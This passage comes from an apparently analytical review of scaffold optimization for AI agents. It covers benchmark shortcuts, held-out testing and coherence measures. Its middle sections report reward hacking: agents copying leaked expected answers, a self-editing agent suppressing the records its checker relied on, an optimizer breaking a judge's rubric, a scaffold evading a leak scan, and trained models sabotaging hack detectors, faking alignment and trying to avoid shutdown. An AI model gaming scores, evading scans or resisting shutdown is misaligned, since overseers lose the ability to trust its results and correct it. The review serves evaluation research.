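| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real Python projects | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

In LiveMath, 21 of the 35 search questions include the option that one of the other answers is correct but a stronger result is provable, and this option is right all 21 times. All three optimizers found the pattern. Lee and colleagues' method wrote code that detects the option's wording and returns it without calling the model. SkillOpt made it the default answer, and Lin and colleagues' method added an instruction to select it. The option also appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is right every time, so the same trick raises the held-out score. With the smallest executor, the evolved scaffold answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 of the other 71.

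CREATE rewards long lists of good answers. The scaffold that evolved for Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20 model calls per question, and giving the original scaffold the same computation recovered 49% of the gain. With a Qwen executor, the original scaffold beat the evolved one when given equal computation. SkillOpt couldn't add calls, and its two searches on this benchmark produced no significant gain. Extra calls may be worth paying for, but a developer can add them without a search, and they don't resolve a conflict between two modules.

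The best evidence of general improvement comes from SWE-bench Verified. The scaffold evolved for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model warns the model when an edit command changes nothing, which would be useful on almost any coding project. It also warns against patches that add 12 or more lines or delete 8 or more, because successful repairs in the search set were short. Disabling the patch-size warning removed 23% of the gain. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the search found a general way to handle replies that the scaffold couldn't parse, and 94% of a 33.3-point gain was not explained by shortcuts or computation. Both scaffolds also helped on held-out tasks.

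Two other scaffolds on this benchmark show why G is only an upper bound. The audit assigned all of their gains to the remainder, yet both did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Their gains on the search set were 8.3 and 12.5 points, or four and six of its 48 tasks, so luck may explain much of the improvement.

Choosing the winner on separate validation tasks helps somewhat. Ding and colleagues tried this in all 16 of their runs with Lee and colleagues' method. It raised the held-out score in 10 runs and lowered it in 6. In 14 runs, the held-out gain was still smaller than the original winner's gain on the search set.

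### A scaffold that never calls the model

An ALFWorld agent receives an instruction, such as putting a clean mug on a shelf, and carries it out by choosing text commands. With its original 66-line scaffold, the 0.8-billion-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B completed none of the 50 search games. Lee and colleagues' method produced a 503-line scaffold that completed all 50 without calling the model. Its code extracts the object and the destination from the instruction by matching fixed patterns. It then looks up where such objects usually are and follows a recipe that uses the fridge for cooling, the microwave for heating and the sink for cleaning.

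This didn't show up in the held-out games. The scaffold completed 93.3% of the 120 test games, although the search set contained none of their bedrooms and only three of their six task types. It also had a recipe for cooling, which no search game required. Ding and colleagues think that the proposer, Claude Opus 4.8, may already have known the benchmark. If so, much of the gain came from that knowledge and had little to do with selection.

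This scaffold records its observations and tries to break out of loops, so in a limited sense it pursues its instructions inside the simulator. The LiveMath code that returns a familiar option has nothing like a goal, since it does the same thing whatever the mathematical question. Both scaffolds avoid conflicts between modules by not calling the model, so their scores are no evidence that optimization can make several model calls work towards one result.

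### Changing the presentation and keeping the tasks

Testing on new tasks exposes a rule that applies only to old ones, such as opening a particular document for a particular question, but not a shortcut that works across the whole benchmark. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. In these documents, 95.2% of the statements of units, such as "in millions of dollars", come right before a table. A scaffold that looks for units just above the table will do well on held-out questions too, but it may fail on documents with a different layout.

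Their method, CHASE, keeps the questions, answers, evidence and scoring fixed while changing how the benchmark presents them. It can move files between folders, for instance, or change the format of search results. The gain that a change destroys is

Δ = [S(evolved) − S(original)] on the released benchmark − [S(evolved) − S(original)] on the altered one.

Including the original scaffold in both brackets matters because a new format may make the tasks harder for any agent. The result counts against the evolved scaffold only if that scaffold loses its lead over the original.

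In each round, a proposer edits the scaffold, and a second coding agent, the *Challenger*, tries to eliminate the resulting score gain by changing how tasks are presented. Automatic checks reject changes that alter the task or its answer. If the gain also disappears on fresh tasks, the change enters an archive. Later scaffolds must keep their gain, within a small tolerance, under every change in the archive.

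In the first round on OfficeQA, the evolved scaffold led the original by 8.16 points. When the Challenger changed how the search results encoded the retrieved text, the evolved scaffold fell 5.10 points behind. No candidate in the second round met the 5-point tolerance, so CHASE returned to the original scaffold. In the third round, it accepted a candidate that led by 4.08 points, or about two of the 49 questions.

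The table compares the final scaffolds with those from HarnessEvolve, an optimizer that checks its edits on held-out validation tasks. Each figure is a scaffold's lead, in percentage points, over the original scaffold on tasks that neither search used.

| Benchmark | HarnessEvolve, released | HarnessEvolve, altered | CHASE, released | CHASE, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger, 208 synthetic accounting tasks | 11.70 | 3.04 | 5.29 | 23.08 |
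| SWE-Bench Pro, 21 coding tasks | 8.57 | 3.81 | 11.43 | 10.48 |
| OfficeQA, 76 questions | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0.88 | 3.51 |

Syn-Ledger is the clearest case, because Zhu and colleagues planted its shortcuts and could remove them all. Without the shortcuts, CHASE's scaffold scored 38.30% and HarnessEvolve's scored 18.27%. But the original scaffold's score also fell, from 81.89% to 15.22%, so the model was relying heavily on the shortcuts before any optimization. Removing them makes Syn-Ledger close to a different benchmark.

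The other two comparisons are weaker. On SWE-Bench Pro, HarnessEvolve's loss is five of 105 runs. CHASE had also selected its scaffold to withstand the same format change, so a change new to both optimizers would be a fairer test. On OfficeQA, HarnessEvolve's small lead didn't shrink under the altered format. On a separate, more informative set of 90 questions about other documents, CHASE scored 30.37%, the original 27.04% and HarnessEvolve 24.07%. The difference between the two optimizers is statistically significant, but CHASE's lead over the original is only three questions.

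Zhu and colleagues also prove that, if the archived changes can be combined to remove every shortcut, there is a bound on how much of a gain can depend on shortcuts. For 76 questions and two versions of the benchmark, the allowance for sampling error alone is about 68 percentage points at 95% confidence, which makes the bound far too loose to certify the OfficeQA result.

CHASE can detect a shortcut that nobody has noticed, whereas the audit by Ding and colleagues relies on an auditor recognizing it in the code or prompts. But CHASE changes how a task is presented, so it exposes only the shortcuts that the change disrupts. For example, rewording the suspicious option in LiveMath would break the code that matches its text, but a model with a written instruction to prefer that option could probably still recognize the reworded version.

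### Gains in one part of the scaffold

A real improvement may come from changing only a small part of a scaffold. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) divided an ALFWorld agent's instructions into four sections: its role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for controlling its progress. They optimized the sections with GEPA, separately and in sequence, using the small model Qwen2.5-7B both to play the games and to rewrite the instructions.

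| What GEPA optimized | Rollouts | Success on 134 held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 64.2% |
| All instructions as one text | 64 | 64.2% |
| Four sections, 16 rollouts each | 64 | 65.7% |
| Control rules only | 32 | 76.1% |
| Control rules only | 64 | 72.4% |

Dividing the budget into four made the search useless. In this set-up, GEPA spends six rollouts comparing an edit with its parent and about ten more testing an edit that passes, so a single accepted edit uses all 16 rollouts. All four sections stayed empty. The resulting agent had the same instructions as the original, so its two extra wins were noise.

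When GEPA optimized only the control rules, using 32 rollouts, it kept four pieces of advice. The agent should skip a repeated action that has returned "Nothing happens", open closed containers before taking things from them, check that it is holding an object before placing it, and stop once it has met the goal. Of the 28 games whose outcome changed, 22 went from failure to success. The improvement was largest in games about examining an object under a lamp, where an agent can easily give up too early. A repeat with 64 rollouts gave a smaller gain that was not quite statistically significant.

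Nguyen and colleagues conclude that most of the value of optimization comes from the control rules. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. In the 32-rollout searches, only the control section ended with any text, so the null results for the other sections show that GEPA kept nothing there, not that better text wouldn't help. In other searches with 60 rollouts per section, all four sections ended with text. The gains from the other three then summed to zero, but the control rules gained only 5.2 points, which wasn't significant. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GEPA kept no control rule even with the full budget.

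The lesson about budgets holds even if the gains come from different modules than they appear to. Suppose a developer gives the planner, searcher, writer and checker equal shares of a small search budget. The optimizer may never accept an edit to the planner or the checker, even if it is free to edit both to resolve a conflict between them. Concentrating the budget on one module avoids this, but rules out repairs that require changing both. A sensible compromise would be a short trial on each module, followed by a longer search over the two that matter most.

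### Gains over successive sets of tasks

Developers will usually want to optimize an agent again when new failures appear. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* tests repeated optimization, first on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2 and then on those 12 plus 10 more. Three optimizers each had 200 rollouts in each round, with GPT-5.5 as the executor. One of them, RELAI-VCL, comes from the company where the paper's authors work. It rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve.

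The table gives successful runs out of the total, calculated from the published pass rates. Each agent attempted every task twice.

| Optimizer | First 12 tasks, after the first round | 10 new tasks, before the second round | All 22 tasks, after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 24 | 10 of 20 | 25 of 44 |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 | 7 of 20 | 32 of 44 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 16 of 24 | 14 of 20 | 26 of 44 |
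| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 | 13 of 20 | 34 of 44 |

GEPA's final 195-line prompt contained five lessons named after individual tasks, with details such as file paths, expected output strings and the dimensions of an image. These lessons help when the same task comes up again. On the new tasks, the agent with the 103-line prompt from the first round had three fewer successes than the original agent. The difference is too small to show that the prompt did harm, but the prompt's contents make harm plausible.

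Lee and colleagues' method made more general repairs in the first round, such as improving how the scaffold detects that a command has finished. It did best on the new tasks, narrowly ahead of RELAI-VCL. But every candidate from the second round scored below the agent it started from, and the final agent did worse than that agent on the combined set.

RELAI-VCL was the only optimizer whose agent improved on the new tasks and improved again after the second round. A plausible reason is its rule against breaking old solutions, which stops one repair from undoing another. The experiment doesn't isolate the rule, though, because RELAI-VCL could also edit more kinds of component than the others. Some of its edits may also suit Terminal-Bench in particular. Its scaffold checks for the task's verifier scripts before finishing, and testing on more tasks from the same benchmark can't show whether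 this check would help elsewhere.

Agents that carry written experience from one task to the next have a similar problem. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Final Scores* that experience from other research tasks raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 0.093 on a 0-to-1 scale but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 0.017.

### New benchmarks and new models

The broadest positive result comes from Xu, whose proposers had to improve one scaffold for five benchmarks at once. On five other benchmarks not used in this stage, the scaffold that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote scored about 12.5 points higher on average than the 49-line original and about as well as Codex, which OpenAI's engineers built.

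Most of the 12.5 points came from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches. On the other four benchmarks, the evolved scaffold scored close to the original. The original lacked basics such as a limit on command output. Adding them is a general improvement, but the experiment is stronger evidence that the model could add missing basics than that it could improve a scaffold beyond them. Matching Codex is more impressive, because Codex already has these basics.

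Several features of this experiment favour general edits. Xu told the proposer in the update prompt that its scaffold would face unseen tasks and different benchmarks. Xu also limited how many lines each round could add, after earlier trials without a limit had accumulated patterns that held only for individual tasks. Xu did not use scores to choose between versions, so the edits' generality came from the variety of the run records, these instructions and limits, and the model's own judgment.

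Specializing later can also raise scores. Xu continued the process on Claw-Eval, one of the five further benchmarks, while mixing in some tasks the agent had already solved. Scores on its multimodal tasks, which involve images, rose by 10.42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 16.98 for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, mainly because the scaffolds handled images better.

Some scaffolds from earlier sections, including the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agent and Lee and colleagues' text classifier, also helped on new benchmarks. Lin and colleagues' scaffold, however, gained almost nothing on software repairs.

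Transfer to another model is weaker evidence of generality than transfer to another benchmark. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent also improved results with models that its search hadn't used, so its edits evidently didn't depend on the quirks of one model. But the 503-line ALFWorld scaffold never calls a model, so its score would be the same with any model.

### Variety in the checklist

The checklist's fourth condition requires varied tasks, so that a patch for a single question isn't enough for a high score. Given this evidence, the condition should also require variation in how the tasks are presented, and preferably in the benchmark. A thousand LiveMath questions would still reward the same multiple-choice trick, and a thousand ALFWorld games would still follow the same templates. A scaffold can reach a perfect score by exploiting such a regularity, without any pressure for its parts to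 work together.

The corrections that carry over to new settings look more like what a coherence argument predicts. In ALFWorld, repeating an action that has just failed uses up one of a limited number of steps and usually changes nothing, like a small version of the taxi ride back to Berkeley. A rule against this helps whether the task involves a mug, a lamp or lettuce, so a search that rewards finished tasks would favor it. The warning about edits that changed nothing is similar, since an agent that submits an unchanged program has wasted its run.

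Such corrections fall far short of giving an agent one consistent ranking of outcomes. An agent can stop repeating failed actions while its planner and checker still apply different standards for what counts as a good source. Each correction supports the coherence argument only for the kind of waste it removes.

Even the rule against repeating failed actions is open to dispute. Nguyen and colleagues count it as general self-correction. Ding and colleagues list a nearly identical rule from SkillOpt's ALFWorld document among their examples of "simulator rules", which they appear to class as overfitting. If their audit disabled it, some of the 44% that they attribute to shortcuts in that case was useful general advice, and G wasn't a true upper bound. Both readings have some basis, because the rule uses the simulator's own phrase, "Nothing happens", but gives advice that would make sense almost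 anywhere. One could settle the matter by changing the simulator's message to "That had no effect" and seeing whether the agent still tries something else.

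## When the optimizing agent games the score

A shortcut like the LiveMath pattern breaks no rule, because the pattern is in the questions. Some searches instead end in *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. For example, an agent might obtain the expected answers, or an edit might stop the scorer from detecting failures. A scaffold search usually involves two agents, the optimizing agent and the agent it optimizes. Reward hacking can look like strong evidence of goal pursuit, since something apparently aimed at the score and got around an obstacle, but that evidence may concern only the optimizing agent, which nobody deploys.

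### The proposer and its product

The proposer has instructions to raise a score. It reads the results and changes course when an edit fails, so it pursues a goal during the search. It produces the composite system that the developer deploys. Whether that system has a goal depends on its own weights, prompts and code, which may contain no mention of the score.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo-Bench*, a benchmark of how well models improve scaffolds, write the two agents separately:

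A<sub>task</sub> = (π, H<sub>t</sub>) and A<sub>evo</sub> = (E, H<sub>evo</sub>).

The product combines the executor π with H<sub>t</sub>, the scaffold after t rounds. The proposer combines a model E with its own scaffold, H<sub>evo</sub>. Edits change only H<sub>t</sub>.

Suppose the proposer for the report-writing agent notices that the grader gives higher scores to reports that call their evidence "robust". It adds a line to the writer's prompt requiring the word, and the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If the developer switches to a grader that penalizes the word while the search is still running, the proposer will remove the line when the score falls, because it is pursuing the score. If the search has already ended, the finished agent will keep writing "robust", because nothing in it responds to the score.

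### How well proposers pursue a score

In the main experiments, Huang and colleagues asked nine proposer models to improve a minimal scaffold for the executor DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each had up to 20 evaluations, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. The proposers could read full results, including expected answers, for 160 tasks. The final scores come from 448 other tasks. The table shows some of the results. In the overall score, search and office work each count twice as much as general tasks.

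| Source of the scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, the lowest score | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| People, with a different scaffold for each area | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

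Most of the improvement came from search tasks, where the starting scaffold had no web tools. Each model had only one run, and in one of these runs, identical versions of a scaffold scored up to 2.2 points apart on the 160 visible tasks, so the half-point gap between the top two models is too small to show which is better. The choice of tasks may also favour the leaders. Huang and colleagues kept tasks on which better scaffolds tended to score higher, judging this with twelve scaffolds written by four models, three of which then took the top three places.

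Some proposers pursued the score rather badly, failing to submit their best version even though they had been instructed to restore it before finishing. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the visible tasks, later broke its scaffold so that 159 of 160 tasks crashed, and submitted a repaired version that scored 45.4. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 46.5 in its third evaluation, dismissed the result as an outlier without retesting that version, and submitted one that scored 42.6. Kimi K2.7 Code did restore its best version. Huang and colleagues judged that even GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the persistence of a human engineer.

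The scaffold GPT-5.6 Sol produced was less unified than its score might suggest. When changes for one kind of task hurt another, GPT-5.6 Sol routed the tasks separately instead of finding a method that worked for all of them. Huang and colleagues describe the finished planner as passive and the verifier as entirely permissive. In the report-writing agent, such a verifier would be a checker that accepts every draft, which wouldn't conflict with the planner but wouldn't help it either.

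### Safeguards and one evasion

The proposers could see expected answers and could have copied them into the product, so Huang and colleagues ran the product in a separate workspace with a frozen copy of its scaffold and a version of each task without answers. Neither agent could reach the scoring code. An automatic scan checked whatever the product retrieved from the web for leaked benchmark answers, and any attempt with a confirmed match scored zero.

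A scan can miss material that an agent has disguised, so a second model audited the full records of both agents in every run. It found efforts to evade the scan only in MiniMax M3's results. Huang and colleagues scored the affected attempts as zero and recalculated the total, which gives the 41.4 in the table. The scaffold was still a large improvement after this correction.

They attribute the evasion to MiniMax M3, the proposer. The attempts they set to zero were runs of the product, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its executor. The audit found no evasion when the same executor worked inside the other eight models' scaffolds, so the behaviour most likely came from the scaffold MiniMax M3 wrote. If so, the executor would probably stop evading the scan if it moved to another scaffold.

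### Failures in loops judged by models

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of automatic prompt optimization in the field, mostly for reviewing contracts, with language models doing much of the grading. The incidents it describes look alike from the scores alone, but different parts of the system caused them.

In the most literal case of gaming, the agents under test found the expected answers in files left over from earlier evaluations and repeated them. They scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% when given the same instructions in a clean workspace without tools. The cheating came to light because the agents passed one faulty case whose expected answer was so unreasonable that no honest analysis would produce it.

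Here the optimized agents themselves aimed at the expected answer, and one wrote in its reasoning that it would output the exact text. But this doesn't show that optimization gave them that aim, because a capable model with access to the answers may use them whether or not anyone has tuned its prompt. Evidence that the optimizer was responsible would have to show that the agents looked for answers more often after optimization than before.

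In another case, the optimizer itself gamed the score. The judge favored explanations that contained certain standard terms, so the optimizer made the agent begin every explanation with them, a habit like that of the agent that writes "robust". The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision at finding defects didn't change.

In a third incident, an optimizer was revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could no longer read the judge's answers and silently recorded a 3 for everything. The judge had usually given 4s and 5s, while human ratings were closer to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the search promoted the broken prompt. A person found the problem in an audit. The placeholder looks more like a careless abbreviation than a plan, and the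 search could promote it without any agent intending to game the score.

Selection can also follow a faulty score without anyone gaming it. In one case, a data error labelled some contracts as compliant when they lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge marked this as wrong, and the optimizer removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. By the coherence argument's logic, the optimizer worked well because it removed behaviour that lowered the score.

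Wahi's remedy is to separate the powers to propose, judge and apply a change. Let M(p) and T(p) be 1 if edit p passes a set of mechanical checks and a model's review, and 0 otherwise. Let R be the pass rate on the visible cases, S the current prompt and S ⊕ p the edited one. The system applies the edit only if M(p) = T(p) = 1, and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The reviewing model can't override the mechanical checks. Wahi also plants cases that an agent can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

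The evidence that the separation of powers works is weak. Wahi credits the checks with 13 rejections or reversals in about 50 rounds, but the list includes the placeholder incident, which a person caught after the automatic selection had approved it. In the best test of generalization, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 visible cases and by 10.5 points, or two cases, on 19 held-out ones. The separation is still sensible because it removes opportunities to game the score, and the incidents show that optimizers will find them.

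### Two perfect scores

The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents edit their own code, so the agent that proposes a change and the agent that results from it are successive versions of the same agent. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce a fault that occurred with very long inputs. The agent's model sometimes wrote that it had run a tool, and described the result, when it had run nothing. A checker scored each of three tasks out of 2 points. It gave up to 1 point for avoiding these false claims and, if there were none, up to 1 more for using tools in every model call.

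Over 150 iterations, one agent scored an average of 1.67 through real improvements, such as deleting claims about tools it hadn't run. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It still made such claims, but it had stopped producing the records the checker needed to detect them, despite instructions to leave those records alone. Zhang and colleagues call this *objective hacking* and trace it to the code change that produced the agent.

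The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that such hacking was more frequent when the code was visible. Hiding it wasn't enough here because the checker relied on records that the agent's code produced. A list of what the optimizer can change should therefore include the scorer and everything it reads.

The agent's parent made the edit, but it is unclear why. The new code still recorded tool use, in a different format, and its comments describe a change to more structured records. The edit may have been an attempt to evade the checker or a clumsy cleanup that happened to stop it from working, and the search would have rewarded either one equally.

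Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, had a second way to notice trouble, because they scored two properties. Their scaffolds write code that has to pass functional tests and resist a known attack. At the end of a search, they select the scaffold whose weaker property is strongest:

H† = arg max<sub>H</sub> min(f<sub>func</sub>(H), f<sub>sec</sub>(H)),

where f<sub>func</sub> and f<sub>sec</sub> are the shares of search tasks on which the code works and on which it is secure. This rule prevents a search from winning by giving up security for function. It doesn't help if both measurements are wrong. A scaffold with a spurious 100% on each would beat every honest candidate.

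Yu and colleagues report such a case, with scores of 100% for function, security, and both together. They call it an artifact and treat it as reward hacking. They conclude that anyone can exploit an acceptance rule based only on feedback from the search tasks, including their own, so acceptance has to depend on held-out security tests. In their system the proposer writes the scaffold, so the gaming would have entered through its edits, and a perfect search score is not evidence of what the resulting agent pursues.

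Some of their other safeguards are meant to prevent similar behaviour. The proposer can edit the scaffold's tests, for instance, so an automatic check rejects any edit that deletes one. The proposer must also quote evidence from run records when it diagnoses a failure, and the program checks that the quotation exists.

With these protections in place, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure on SecRepoBench, a set of repairs to C and C++ projects, rose from 46.7% to 76.7% on the search tasks. It also rose from 50.0% to 86.7% on 30 held-out tasks with familiar types of crash, and from 36.7% to 66.7% on 30 with unfamiliar types. Gaming the search score would not easily explain gains this large on tasks outside the search.

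An ordinary search winner scored 35.0% on the same 60 held-out tasks, against 43.3% for the original scaffold. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop in different places to tuning to the search set, the lack of feedback from real attacks, and rewriting the whole scaffold at once. The drop is about five tasks, which is too small to show which explanation is right.

### When gaming could be passed on

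An agent that edits itself could pass on a tendency to game its score, as well as a changed record format. That tendency can grow over generations only if it depends on something the search can change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model's weights and the prompt that asks for improvements stay fixed, and a descendant inherits only the altered code. Any inclination the model had to interfere with a checker was therefore already there in the first generation.

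Hyperagents are a more plausible route, since they can rewrite their own editing procedure and leave notes for their successors. A note describing a weakness in the scorer could help later generations exploit it, and the search would favour agents that carry the note. The part that edits the program would then get better at pursuing the score, though the part that does the tasks might never read the note. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that self-improvement could amplify misalignment over generations if the benchmarks leave out safety, but they found no harmful behaviour in their own agents.

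Training the weights on a gamed score reinforces gaming directly. A run that copies the expected answer earns the same reward as one that succeeds honestly, so GRPO reinforces both equally. If the same model later serves as both proposer and executor, the change affects both roles.

Two studies from 2025 examined whether such training also changes behaviour elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through synthetic documents or prompts. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating, and it learned to cheat. When the model later worked on the project's own code, in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage a tool for detecting reward hacking. When the researchers asked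 about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear aligned while hiding other aims. Ordinary safety training fixed its behaviour in conversations but not in agentic tasks.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua, Betley and colleagues, 2025) used supervised learning to train models on over a thousand examples of harmless cheating in tasks such as writing poems and short functions. The trained models also gamed scores in new settings and preferred less knowledgeable graders. The trained GPT-4.1 also sometimes gave harmful advice or tried to avoid being shut down.

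These results show that gaming learned in one place can spread through the weights, but they are weaker evidence that training creates a consistent desire for reward. In the first study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. The rewards for cheating were the same with and without this instruction, so selection for score alone can't explain the spread. It seems to depend on what the model learns about the kind of agent that cheats. Both studies trained models on cheating far more deliberately than a developer normally would, so their percentages don't predict what would happen in an ordinary training run.

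### Many agents and one score

Gaming could also involve many agents. Suppose a developer runs many copies of an agent on the same evaluation and intends to keep them apart, but they find a way to exchange messages, and some work together to find out how the scorer works. Copies of one model that face the same score are likely to try similar things, so they could cooperate even if no one had selected the group for it. From outside, they would still look like one system pursuing one goal. To attribute the cooperation to end-to-end optimization, one would have to show that the developer had scored and changed the agents together as one system.

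## Testing the optimized system for coherence

Researchers have developed tests that measure consistent choice and steady goal pursuit more directly than a benchmark score does, but mostly for models on their own or for agents with fixed scaffolds. A developer who wants to know how an optimizer changed a composite system has to adapt these tests.

### Fitting choices to a utility function

A model's choices between many pairs of outcomes can show whether it ranks them consistently. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models this way, using 500 outcomes. Each prompt described two outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property, and required the answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

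They then fitted a *Thurstonian* model to these choices. It treats the utility of an outcome x as a random draw with mean μ<sub>x</sub> and variance σ<sub>x</sub>², so that a chooser can waver between two close options. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability. The fitting program adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the choices as closely as possible.

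Suppose three outcomes have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The first should beat the second 84% of the time, as should the second the third, and the first should beat the third 98% of the time. If the third beats the first 84% of the time, the choices form a cycle that no set of means can reproduce. The best fit then gives all three outcomes the same utility and predicts a 50% chance of either outcome winning each comparison. The fit can fail because the researchers fix the outcomes in advance. If outcomes could be whole histories, any behaviour would fit some utility function.

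A utility function fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of options were circular (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with the 25% expected from random choices. These models also valued gambles at close to the probability-weighted average value of the prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

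A forced choice can't reveal the preference gaps that Thornley describes, because a model with a gap still has to answer A or B. If it picks each option half the time, it looks indifferent. Thornley's test of adding a dollar to one option would distinguish a gap from indifference. A model that always answers "A" also scores 50% for each option when the researchers average over both orders.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the effect of option labels separately. They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios by answering with a single letter. Every model preferred portfolios with higher returns and lower risk, and circular choices were rare. But when both options were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models favoured one label by more than 95 to 5 on average.

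That bias is harmless when the options are identical. A more serious problem appeared when Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than both others, which should not have affected the choice between the first two. Gemma 4's average score on this test corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds between them. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most stable model, it corresponds to a change of about a sixth. The order of the models' preferences stayed fairly stable, but the strength of those preferences did not, which can change a choice when two options are close. The models had no chance to reason before answering, so these figures may overstate the problem for agents that deliberate.

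*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) found much less consistency. Models chose a number from 1 to 3 and scored that many points. In five versions of the test, choosing 3 also brought a consequence such as shutdown or tighter human oversight, at a stated intensity from 0 to 10. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned free time. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed what the paper counts as meaningful coherence, and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

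The 26 are weak evidence against a consistent ranking, because a model that takes the points at every intensity may care only about points, as its prompt instructs. Mikaelson and colleagues also report unstable switches in 45.8% of combinations, which are harder to reconcile with a consistent ranking.

### Rankings that don't act as incentives

A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026). They first fitted a ranking to each model's choices in four areas, such as which government policies to adopt. The rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889.

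The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents, and translations. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each task had two versions of the prompt, one with an outcome the model had ranked highly and one with an outcome it had ranked low. Language-model judges compared the two entries without seeing the prompts. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

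| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Added instruction to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause instead of no stated cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The effort instruction improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models had room to improve. The harmful causes made the writing worse, so at least some stated consequences affect the writing, though this may reflect training against helping with harm rather than the model's own ranking.

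The experiment shows that a good utility fit is not evidence of goal pursuit. The 60% result from Mazeika and colleagues doesn't conflict with this, because naming a painting is still a choice between outcomes and takes no sustained effort. The experiment doesn't rule out that the rankings sometimes influence behaviour, since a model could have a reason to write equally well for any sponsor: the user asked for good writing either way.

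If the optimizer changes only prompts and code, a model tested outside the scaffold will give the same answers before and after optimization. A coherence test can therefore detect an effect of the optimization only if it presents its choices inside the running agent.

### Keeping to a goal over a long run

An agent can start a task with the right goal and gradually abandon it. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway et al., 2025) studied this in a simulated investment fund. The agent had tools for buying and selling shares and instructions to pursue a goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Profitable companies had high emissions, so each purchase favored either profit or low emissions at the expense of the other.

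In some runs, emails and news articles pressured the agent to pursue the opposite goal. In others, the agent had to pursue profits for 2 to 64 steps as a means to its main goal and then switch back. Arike and colleagues scored drift in two ways. Drift through action is the fall in the share of the budget invested in the right companies between an undisturbed run and a test run, so a fall from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. Drift through inaction is the extra share of the portfolio that remains in holdings the agent should have sold.

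Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs that required a switch. But when it was also under pressure, it scored 0.72 for drift through inaction after 64 steps (about 90,000 tokens) of pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps, without any pressure. Most agents were better at buying the right shares than at selling the wrong ones.

The scaffold's wording also affected drift. In the pressure runs, every model drifted significantly less when a short addition to the instructions told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should spend its whole budget on it. The researchers wrote this addition by hand, but a prompt optimizer could easily find a similar one.

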